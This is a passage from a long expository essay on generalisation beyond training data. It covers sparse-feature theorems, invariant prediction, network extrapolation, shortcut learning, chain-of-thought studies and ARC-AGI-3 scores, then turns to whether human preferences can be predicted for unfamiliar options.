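The theorem covers novelty only in features that don't affect the outcome. It does not justify the baker's prediction for 260 degrees, because temperature affects the loaf and none of her loaves was baked at that heat. It does not cover 220 degrees for 50 minutes either, since that combination is new even though both figures are in her records. Nor does it let her ignore the altitude of the mountain village, because altitude also affects the loaf. Aaronson and colleagues also combine the theorem with the weight ratio, which lets the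 distribution of the relevant features change somewhat. The guarantee still fails if a combination of relevant features that never occurred in training is common in use.

### Are the features given?

Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the world comes to us through distinguished features, such as the channels of sight and hearing. Without this assumption, the grue speaker can again object to counting features. If the recorded feature is "emerald or sapphire" with its values swapped after the date, the grue rule uses one feature and the green rule uses two.

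They address part of this problem by proving a similar theorem for *subspace juntas*, rules that depend on a small number of weighted sums of the features. The number of sums a rule needs stays the same if someone mixes the features linearly, for example by recording the sum and difference of two measurements instead of the measurements themselves. But flipping a feature after a certain date is not a linear mixture, so the theorem does not rule out the grue speaker's description.

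Sparsity thus moves the riddle from the choice of rules to the choice of features. This helps because people can often agree on the features. A census form, for instance, fixes them before anyone chooses a rule. The benefit is less clear for photographs, where the features are pixels and no small set of pixels shows whether an animal is a cat. A network has to construct more useful features, and the training data may not determine which ones it constructs.

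To illustrate the theorem, Aaronson and colleagues used US census data for 2024 to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They fitted models to Californians and tested them on 58,797 Texans. Expanding the survey answers gave 711 columns, and a penalty controlled how many of these each model used. Each score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for high and low earners.

| Columns used (average) | Other Californians | Texans |
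|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |

Beyond about 100 columns, extra features stopped helping in Texas and then reduced accuracy there slightly, by 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy in California hardly changed, so there was no reason to prefer 102 columns to 449 based on the Californian scores alone. The models with more columns also used features whose distribution differed more between the states, but the researchers describe the result as an association. They compared the features one at a time, not in combination, and they do not know which ones the true rule uses.

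### Learning which relations are stable

Data from several settings might show which features to trust when nobody knows beforehand. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, argues that generalising to a new distribution is impossible without assumptions, and looks for assumptions weak enough to be roughly true but strong enough to help. One candidate is *invariance*, the assumption that a relation that stayed the same across settings will stay the same in the next one.

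Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this into a statistical method in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016). The method tests whether each subset of the features has the same relation to the answer in all the settings. It keeps only the features that belong to every subset that passes.

Suppose a lung disease affects 40 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers in two towns. Half the people in the first town smoke, and 80 per cent in the second. In both towns, 80 per cent of people with the disease cough. Dust makes 40 per cent of people without the disease cough in the second town, compared with 10 per cent in the first. The method would compare the following figures.

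| People considered | Share with the disease, first town | Share with the disease, second town |
|---|---|---|
| everyone | 25% | 34% |
| smokers | 40% | 40% |
| people who cough | 73% | 51% |
| smokers who cough | 84% | 57% |

Only smoking has the same relation to the disease in both towns, so the method keeps smoking and drops coughing. A forecaster in a third town can use smoking and ignore the dust. Dropping coughing makes predictions in the first town a good deal less accurate, because coughing predicted the disease better than smoking did there.

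If the settings do not affect the answer directly and the features share no hidden causes with it, then with high probability every feature the method returns is a cause of the answer. The method may also return no features. If the two towns had been identical, for example, every relation would have passed, including the one that uses no features, so no feature would have belonged to every passing subset. The method therefore needs settings that differ in informative ways.

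Testing subsets of the inputs makes little sense for photographs, since no single pixel causes the object shown to be a cat. Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed *invariant risk minimisation* for such data in 2019. A network computes new features from the image, and a final step turns them into a prediction. Ordinary training minimises the average error. Invariant risk minimisation also requires the same final step to be the best one for each training setting separately. Because this condition is hard to enforce exactly, in practice Arjovsky and his colleagues used a penalty for departing from it.

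They tested it on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75 per cent of them. They then coloured the digits so that colour predicted 80 per cent of the labels in one training setting and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test. A program trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and got about 17 per cent right in the test, while their method got about 67 per cent.

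In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski studied a model in which some hidden features have a stable relation to the answer and others have a relation that varies between settings. When the features combine linearly, invariant risk minimisation may be reliable only if there are more training settings than unstable features. With fewer settings, some combination of the unstable features can happen to look stable in all of them and predict better than the truly stable features, so the method will select it. Two settings were enough for the coloured digits, where the designers had made colour the only misleading feature, but ordinary photographs may have hundreds.

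A worse problem arises without the linear assumption. A rule can come very close to meeting the condition in all the training settings and still behave like an ordinarily trained rule in a setting that differs enough from them. The guarantee then fails in the distant settings the method was meant to handle.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's inventors, then compared it and other methods with ordinary training in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They used the same kind of network for every method, tuned each method's settings with equal effort, and tested them all on seven collections of images from varied sources. On average, no other method beat carefully done ordinary training by an appreciable margin.

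The comparison shows that much of the progress reported earlier came from comparing against weak baselines. It does not refute the theorems about invariance, since nobody knows whether those collections meet the theorems' assumptions. It also exposed a problem with tuning. A researcher who picks the best version of a method using held-out images from the training settings will favour versions that exploit misleading clues, because those clues still work there. Using images from the test setting avoids this, but then the setting is no longer unseen.

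### Learners that decline to answer

Another approach lets the learner decline to predict on some cases. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives one such method. The learner has labelled training cases and the unlabelled new cases. The method assumes that the true rule belongs to the class of rules the learner considers and is the same for the training and new cases.

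1. It finds a rule that fits the training data.
2. It looks for a second rule that also fits the training data but disagrees with the first on many of the new cases.
3. It declines to answer wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search on the new cases that remain.
4. When no such rival is left, it answers the remaining cases using the first rule.

The true rule also fits the training data, so by then it can disagree with the first rule on only a few of the cases answered. This guarantee holds for any new distribution, even one an adversary has chosen. The learner also refuses few cases from the training distribution, because rules that fit enough training data seldom disagree about those.

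How often the learner must refuse to predict depends on its class of rules. If the class contains the rule that swaps cats and dogs when the corner pixel is yellow, the learner must refuse every photograph with a yellow corner pixel. Likewise, if the class contains the grue rule, the learner must refuse to predict the colour of any emerald after the date in that rule. Refusing is therefore informative only if the learner has already excluded such rules, for example by requiring its rules to be sparse.

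Searching for rivals can also take an impractical amount of computation. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024), Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan require the learner either to reject the new distribution as a whole or to produce a rule that is accurate on it. The learner must accept the distribution if it has not changed. For some simple classes, such as rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, they found efficient tests that work partly by comparing summary statistics of the old and new cases. These tests require training data with a known, well-behaved distribution, such as the bell curve.

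Both methods use the new cases but not their answers, and their strongest guarantees assume that one rule in the class is right both before and after the change. On the street with two collection days, either method would detect nothing unusual about the even house numbers and predict Monday for all of them.

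## How trained models behave on unfamiliar inputs

The impossibility theorems describe the worst case for unfamiliar inputs. A particular model's prediction for such an input depends on its design and training, and for simple networks we can work out what that prediction will be.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Many neural networks consist of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results to a constant. It outputs the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise. With a single input, the unit's graph is flat on one side of some point and a sloping straight line on the other. A network that adds up the outputs of one layer of these units therefore has a graph of straight pieces joined at kinks.

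Suppose such a network learns y = x² from examples between x = 0 and x = 2. If r(z) stands for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise, four units are enough for a close fit:

prediction = 0.5·r(x) + r(x − 0.5) + r(x − 1) + r(x − 1.5)

This equals x² at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and between these points it is at most 0.0625 too high. Above 1.5 all four units are active, so the prediction rises by 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.5 each time x increases by 1, however large x becomes.

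| x | x² | network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 |
| 10 | 100 | 32 |

A thousand units with kinks between 0 and 2 would fit x² almost perfectly on that interval. Past the last kink, their slope would stay close to 4, the slope of x² at x = 2, so they would still predict only about 36 at x = 10, where x² is 100.

A network could also have a kink at x = 5, where no training example would reveal it. The design implies only that the graph becomes straight eventually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that in practice it becomes straight almost as soon as the data end. They trained networks by gradient descent, the usual procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and then fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range. R², which is 1 for a perfect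 fit and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average, always exceeded 0.99. They also proved that in two-layer networks the slope approaches a constant along any direction from the origin, and that the remaining difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but their experiments showed the same behaviour in ordinary networks.

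So the failures are predictable. Beyond their training data, the networks did well on linear functions but badly on squares, cosines and square roots. Even a linear function required training examples in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one feature had the same value in all the examples, as altitude did in the baker's records, or when some features took only positive values. With d features, a linear formula can be recovered from d suitable examples, but the corresponding theorem for networks uses 2d, one on each side of zero for every feature, because the slope of a network's output can change at zero.

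Designers can avoid the problem by building the right curve into the network. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network of units that square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well. A four-layer network of the same units did not, since squaring a square gives a higher power. A more useful example is finding the length of the shortest route to a town. This is the smallest value, over all the town's neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting road. If the designer builds in "take the smallest", the network only has to learn addition, which is linear. These networks predicted well on larger maps than any they had trained on. Gauss's prediction for Ceres succeeded for much the same reason, since he assumed the orbit was an ellipse and used the observations to work out which one.

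### Shortcuts

A model can fail on photographs even when every feature stays within the range seen in training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. For instance, a model may recognise camels by the sand around them. According to the summary of this research in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn easy features, such as background or texture, when these are enough to classify the training images correctly.

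A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that in the training photographs every camel stands on sand and every cow on grass. Let the animal's shape count as +1 for a camel and −1 for a cow. The background fills more of the picture, so let it count as +3 for sand and −3 for grass. The model computes

w₁ × shape + w₂ × background

and should give +1 for camels and −1 for cows. Both weights start at zero. Each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so w₂ grows three times as fast as w₁. The error reaches zero when w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, which happens at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. For a camel on grass, the model then gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it classifies the camel as a cow.

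Weights of 1 for shape and 0 for background would have fitted the training photographs equally well. The training procedure favoured the background because its signal was larger. If the collection had included some camels on grass, only weights of 1 and 0 would have fitted every photograph, although with very few such photographs, training would have taken a long time to reach those weights.

Xu and colleagues connect such cases to their theorem. A training set in which camels appear only in deserts lacks some combinations of features, so it does not cover all directions, and their guarantee for linear functions no longer applies.

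### Do scores on old data predict scores on new data?

For years researchers compared image classifiers on the same few test sets, so they had reason to worry that they had gradually tuned the models to those images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht and colleagues, 2019) examined this by following the original procedures as closely as possible to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

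The order of the models stayed almost the same on the new images, and each point of improvement on the old test went with more than a point on the new one. For example, a model that scored 70 per cent on the old images might score 56 on the new ones, while one that scored 80 might score 69. If tuning had caused the drop, the models with the best scores on the old images should have lost part of their lead. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. This is a concern for anyone who relies on the i.i.d. assumption, because the researchers had deliberately tried to reproduce the original distribution and did not quite manage it.

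In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues reported that the close relation between accuracy on old and new data also held for satellite images and photographs of wild animals, regardless of model design, amount of data or length of training. The relation was tighter than the theory in the previous section gave reason to expect, since a bound that includes an unknown λ is compatible with almost any pattern. The exceptions included some artificial distortions of the CIFAR-10 images and a collection of tissue samples. Miller and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on how a shift changes the spread of the features and the correlations between them.

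Even with a close relation of this kind, the best model may do poorly, because every model may lose 20 points and still keep its rank.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) later found that the order can reverse. The researchers coloured handwritten digits so that the colour gave a slight clue to the answer, and mislabelled some of the training images. Accuracy on the old and new distributions rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, the models that scored higher on the old distribution scored lower on the new one. Satellite images with wrong labels gave the same result, but the normal relation returned when the researchers used clean labels or stopped training before the models had fitted all the wrong ones. To reproduce a wrong label, a model has to use something other than what makes the right answer right, which probably lowers its accuracy on other inputs.

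In chemistry, *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) likewise concludes that a strong positive relation between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data is not guaranteed for every kind of shift, and advises choosing models with the intended use in mind. Large losses in accuracy also remain common. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites WILDS, a set of ten real-world datasets, as showing that substantial gaps persist under natural shifts even for methods that excel on artificial ones. By 2026, accuracy on familiar data was still a sensible guide to which model to try first, but it predicted poorly how well that model would do on unfamiliar data, and could favour the wrong model when the data were badly labelled.

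### How many of these tests reach outside the data?

The cases in the tests so far differ in some way from the training data, but they may still lie within its support. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) examined this question with more than 700 tests. Each model predicted a material's formation energy, the energy gained or lost when the material forms from its elements. The researchers removed a whole group of materials from the training data, such as everything containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and tested the model on that group.

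Most of the tests turned out to be easy. In one database, a neural network designed for crystals reached an R² above 0.95 for 85 per cent of the elements left out of training. A much simpler method, which combines many decision trees, did so for 68 per cent. But nearly all the models failed badly on some elements, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

To explain the difference, Li and colleagues compressed a model's internal representations of the materials to two dimensions and measured how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. When they left magnesium out of the training data, 76 per cent of the test materials lay in well-covered regions. When they left out oxygen, 87 per cent lay outside such regions. R² was close to zero for those materials but above 0.9 for some of the rest. They also repeated a test on materials with five or more elements, using training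 data with at most four. Of the test materials, 92 per cent lay inside the training region, and the models made smaller errors on them than on an ordinary test, although other researchers had presented success on the five-element test as a new ability that appears in large models.

Two-dimensional drawings can mislead, as Balestriero and colleagues showed, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that density was only loosely related to the error on any single material. The effect of extra training data is better evidence, because it does not depend on the drawing. On materials with five or more elements, the errors fell steadily as the training set grew. On hydrogen compounds, a model trained on a million materials without hydrogen made errors about five times as large as those of one trained on ten thousand. The larger training set had fitted the model more closely to a relation between chemistry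 and energy that hydrogen does not follow. The errors were mostly in one direction, however, so a few measurements might be enough to correct the bias. For one model, the predicted and true energies of the hydrogen compounds still had a correlation of 0.7, so it could help to rank them.

The same study contains another exception to the pattern Miller and colleagues reported. The random forest, another method that combines decision trees, was the weakest model on the ordinary test in that database but came first or second on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

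Corfield's point about description also applies here. Most of the models describe an element by attributes such as its row and column in the periodic table, so a missing element has known neighbours on several sides. With attributes like these, about 1,200 materials made from six neighbouring metals were enough to predict any one of the six from the other five, with R² between 0.87 and 0.93. A language model given written descriptions of the crystals did worst on most of the missing elements. The symbol for a missing element may be an unfamiliar word to such a model, with nothing to show which elements it resembles.

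It is harder to tell whether an input is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the web, because people outside the company that built it often cannot find out what was in the training data. Standard tests of image models check whether a model that has learned from photographs can recognise the same objects in, say, drawings. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) examined such tests and found that their categories of image were not well separated. It suggests that the tests are too easy for large models, possibly because similar images were already in the models' original training data. A drawing of a dog can differ from the photographs used in an experiment but still resemble images the model saw before the experiment began.

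### Chains of reasoning

One way around this difficulty is to train a model from scratch on artificial data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to study *chain-of-thought reasoning*, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The data consists of strings of letters and two operations on them. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model learns to carry out two operations in a row and to write down the intermediate string.

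The models got the whole chain right every time on pairs of operations that had occurred in training, but almost always failed on new pairs.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

The models got the right answer in the second row only because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order, so following the steps they had learned in training still worked. The models also failed when the strings changed length. After training on four-letter strings, they added or dropped letters when given three or five, apparently to get back to four.

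Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that their model had only about 600,000 parameters. He argues that following a fixed recipe is computation rather than reasoning, which involves choosing between approaches and abandoning bad ones. He also objects that the researchers did not compare the model with people, who do worse outside their own field too.

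The current version of the paper partly answers the objection about size. It reports similar patterns in models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that the researchers trained further on the letter task. Goedecke's other objections still apply. The further training also shows what a large model learns from a narrow set of examples, which may differ from what it learned earlier from much broader data.

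The paper's theorem adds less than it seems to, because it allows complete failure on pairs of operations that never occurred in training but gives no reason to expect it. The theorem bounds the error on new cases by the sum of the training error, a small term for sampling, and 2B times the distance between the distributions, where B is the largest possible loss and the distance runs from 0 to 1. For a pair that never occurred in training, the distance is 1. The bound is then at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so any error would satisfy it.

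In the experiment, three pairs of operations fit the rule "carry out whatever the instructions name", but they also fit rules that treat the fourth pair differently. Zhao and colleagues found that a very small amount of new data, roughly 0.015 per cent, was enough for the models to adapt quickly to the missing pair, much as a few camels on grass can rule out the background as a clue. They take this as support for their view that performance depends on what the data cover. The quick adaptation also suggests that the models were close to the general rule and needed only more observations to settle on it.

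Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, describe conditions under which models can handle new combinations of familiar steps. The model sees every kind of single step in training, but never the whole task. Suppose it gets each step wrong in at most 0.1 per cent of cases when the steps before it were right. Any chain that fails must have a first wrong step, so a chain of 20 steps fails in at most 20 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of cases. Liang and colleagues prove a more general bound of this type. In their experiments on symbol tasks and school mathematics problems, models that wrote out their steps could handle longer chains than those in training, provided they also explicitly tracked the current state.

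The condition that each step must be familiar, including the situation in which it comes up, may explain much of the disagreement. The models that failed on shift–shift had often performed a shift, but never straight after another shift. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports another success, in which a model trained only on problems of at most four steps solved problems with up to eleven. However, *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) proves, for an idealised form of training and a fixed alphabet, that models of this type cannot generalise to every length on certain harder problems, even if they write out their steps.

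### Unfamiliar games

A different approach is to test finished models on unpublished tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out what the moves do and what the goal is by trying things. People can solve all of the games, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score of any leading AI system at the release in March 2026, with 0.37 per cent.

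That number depends on how many actions the system took, so it is not the share of games solved. The score for each level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², capped at 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that completes a level in 100 actions when this person needed 10 therefore scores 1 per cent for that level.

Scores rose quickly over the following months.

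| System | Reported in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

In July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the 7.8 per cent scandalously low compared with people, but added that models would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year if the trend continued. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to a model and returns its moves. On 28 October, EconoTimes still reported the same two figures.

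The gap between the figures comes largely from memory. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves, while the other harness also preserves its earlier reasoning. OpenAI had made a similar point in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3 per cent when OpenAI let it keep that reasoning. Some of the early failures therefore reflected the test set-up as well as the models' ability to deal with novelty.

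The later scores are strong evidence that trained models can do more than repeat patterns from their data. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It also reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and used them to plan, so something in its training evidently carried over to games it had not played.

It is much harder to say how far those games lay from its training data. Developers could study the published examples from March onwards and train later models on similar games, which would bring the hidden ones closer to the data. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, but gives no evidence that Anthropic trained it on the actual test. It also describes Witness, a private collection of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less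 over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. That is only one game, but the result fits what one would expect from training on a particular type of puzzle. There was also a clear case of narrow success in March, when Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had written by hand and scored 97.1 per cent on a game they knew but zero on one they did not.

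The games also differ from most of the predictions discussed so far because players can learn from each move. A player who pushes a block and watches it pass through a wall can use that observation to choose the next move. Hume's Philo thought that only new experiments could show whether a change of circumstances matters, and ARC-AGI-3 gives higher scores to systems that carry out such experiments efficiently. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can learn quickly in an unfamiliar place where mistakes do little harm. It is much weaker evidence that the system can get a prediction right the first time, as the baker must when choosing an oven temperature for a single loaf in the mountains.

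## Whether human preferences hold when new options appear

A player in ARC-AGI-3 can try a move and see what happens. Someone deciding whether to take a new drug or move into a new kind of home often has to choose first and find out afterwards. To predict that choice, a forecaster may have nothing to go on but the person's earlier choices among other things. The options open to someone at one time are their *menu*, and a *preference* is a ranking of one option over another. One can then argue that past choices are a poor guide to new menus:

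1. We know people's preferences from the choices they made on past menus.
2. Some new options differ from the old ones in respects that those menus never varied.
3. People have never formed preferences about those respects, or have never tested them.
4. Past choices therefore do not justify predictions about what people will choose when such options appear.

### What past choices leave open

Suppose Anna has rented several flats, and her choices show that she will pay $10 more a month to shorten her commute by a minute. An economist can represent this with a *utility function*, which gives each option a number, higher for the options she prefers:

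utility = −rent − 10 × minutes + c × boat

Here "boat" is 1 for a houseboat and 0 for any other home. No landlord ever offered Anna a houseboat, so the last term was zero in all her choices, and every value of c fits them equally well. The baker had the same problem with altitude. Offered a houseboat for $300 less than her flat, with the same commute, Anna will take it if c is above −300 and refuse it if c is below.

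A person's choices can show whether they like a feature only if the options they chose between differed in that feature. Suppose Anna once chose among flats in a cold city and later among flats in a warm one. In each city, the weather added the same amount to the utility of every flat, so it could not affect which one she took. Her choices therefore give no evidence about whether she likes warm weather, even though she has lived in both climates.

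The first premise is too strong, because people also say what they want, and a forecaster can look at what other tenants thought of houseboats. Some economists would defend it by defining preferences in terms of choices. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) report in *Preference Change* that economists have commonly treated talk of preferences as shorthand for behaviour. On this view, someone strictly prefers A to B if and only if she never chooses B over A when both are available. But Anna has never been offered the houseboat and the flat together, so she has never chosen either over the other. The definition then implies that she strictly prefers each to the other, which is absurd. To avoid this, the definition has to cover choices she *would* make, which her record doesn't contain. Strohmaier and Messerli themselves take preferences to be mental states that cause choices, so evidence other than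 choices can bear on them.

The second premise is trivially true of every option, because tomorrow's flat has a later date than any flat before it. As with Corfield's photographs of digits, what counts as new depends on how the options are described. The premise only matters when the chooser cares about how the option is new, and her past choices can't show whether she does.

A forecaster may still be able to limit how much Anna cares about living on water. If the houseboat were $2,000 a month cheaper, she would take it unless she would pay more than that to avoid living on water. A forecaster with good reason to think that few people would pay that much could predict her choice without knowing c. So past choices *alone* do not justify the prediction. It also needs a premise about how much the new feature could matter.

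The third premise is the most doubtful. Decision theorists often assume that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. If that were true, Anna would already have a ranking that includes houseboats. Strohmaier and Messerli point out how unlikely this is for someone browsing a film streaming service, who surely has no settled ranking of everything on it. But saying that her preference is "not formed or tested", or "not stable", could mean any of four things:

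- Anna already has a preference about houseboats, but nobody has seen her act on it.
- She has a fixed taste that she can discover only by living on one.
- She will construct a preference when someone asks her, and it will depend on how they ask.
- Living on a houseboat will change what she wants.

The first situation is the easiest of the four for a forecaster. If Anna gets seasick and has always refused to take ferries, her refusals are evidence about how she would feel about a houseboat, and she could probably just tell us.

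### Tastes that people have to discover

The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but discover them through practice and feedback. In *Preference Discovery* (2019), Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig describe how one of them assumed celeriac was nasty until she tried it and liked it. They cite research by Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell which found that people predict their own enjoyment fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate, but new options are less familiar.

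An experiment in February 2018 tested how much people learn when they have to discover their tastes by trying things. The 646 participants played an online game with bread and ten made-up fruits, all at the same price per unit. Bread was always worth 65 points a unit. Each fruit had a hidden value between 50 and 80 points a unit, which differed from player to player. Players earned a dollar for every thousand points.

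1. At the start, players saw a guess at the value of each fruit. It was the true value plus a random error of up to 25 points for some players and 49 for others.
2. In each round they could buy three units of food, or six in some versions. Any given fruit was on sale in a quarter or a half of the rounds.
3. Buying one unit of a fruit replaced the guess with the true value for the rest of the game.
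4. The game ended after 10 rounds for some players and 20 for others.

Most players tried most of the foods and then stopped trying new ones. After 20 rounds, they had tried about 87 per cent of the foods on average, and half of the players had tried everything. In the 10-round game, only 16 per cent of players tried everything. In the longer game, three quarters of the players tried nothing new in the last five rounds. Players were less likely to have tried a fruit if it was rare, if their first guess was low, or if the alternatives looked good.

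Most of the players' remaining mistakes were underestimates. By round 20, they undervalued the fruits they had not tried by about 15 points on average. Players who overrate a fruit buy it and correct their mistake, but those who underrate it don't buy it, so they don't find out. At the end of the longer game, about a third of the players had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that really was better. The proportion falls to 12 per cent if we assume that players would also try less promising fruits to learn about them.

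Suppose a player guesses that a fruit is worth 55 points to her, when it is actually worth 75. She expects bread to be worth more, so she buys bread in every round. A forecaster who concludes from these consistent choices that she prefers bread will be right every time until someone gives her the fruit. After one taste, she will buy the fruit whenever she can. Delaney and colleagues conclude that stable choices are no sign that people know their own tastes, because people who stop trying new things also stop learning.

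The researchers assigned the values themselves, so the experiment shows what happens if people have fixed tastes to discover, but not that they have them. Players also erred in 21 per cent of choices by buying a food they had already tried when they knew that another on sale was worth more. A reversal in a record of choices can therefore be a mistake rather than a discovery.

### Preferences that people construct

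The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no existing ranking of their options and form one when a question requires it. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had tested gamblers in a Las Vegas casino with two bets. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave two chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and ten chances in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average.

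The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but when they had to name a selling price for each, they asked more for the long shot about 88 per cent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the long shot. The usual explanation is that pricing a bet draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing between bets draws attention to the chance of winning. If so, the gamblers had no single ranking that both questions measured.

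In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that an arbitrary number changed how much students would pay for products but hardly affected how they ranked similar ones. They showed students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. The fifth of the students with the highest digits would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

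In another of their experiments, students listened to an unpleasant noise and said how much they would want to be paid to hear it again. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises. Discovery can't explain the difference, because all the students had already heard it. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated this experiment in 2014 and found a weaker effect, so the size of such effects is uncertain.

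Not all the evidence favours construction. Delaney and colleagues cite a study by Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker in which people chose repeatedly between risky prospects. Their choices came closer to a standard rule of consistency when they saw the outcome of each choice, but not when they got no feedback. This fits Plott's view better than Slovic's, at least for bets, where the outcome is money and people know roughly how much they value it.

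A choice can be predictable even when the preference behind it is constructed. Someone who knew the students' social security numbers could have predicted their offers better than someone who knew only what they had bought before. To predict such choices, a forecaster needs to know how a seller or a survey will present the new option, which past choices do not reveal.

### Options that change the chooser

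In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it and say it is wonderful, though they can't explain it to anyone who is still human. She can't work out what it would be like for her. Her friends' enthusiasm is also hard to interpret, because becoming vampires may have given them the tastes that make them enjoy it.

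According to Paul, such a choice can teach people something they could not have learned any other way, as tasting a new fruit does, and it can also change what they care about. She argues that having a first child usually does both. Someone who values quiet and free time above everything else may value their child far more after becoming a parent. Neither ranking is mistaken, so it would be wrong to say that the parent discovered what they had preferred all along.

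The natural objection is that people can consult statistics on how satisfied other parents are. Paul replies that a person can't learn from an average how she herself will respond, or whether her present or future preferences should decide. This reply is about how someone should choose, so it has less force against a forecaster, who can learn a good deal from what other people chose before and after having children. But the future parent's own past choices reflect the preferences she has now, so they may help predict whether she will have a child but are a much weaker guide to what she will choose as a parent.

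### The case for stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and to explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices, incomes and skills. On their account, people ultimately want things they produce from goods, time and skill, such as health or the enjoyment of music, rather than the goods themselves.

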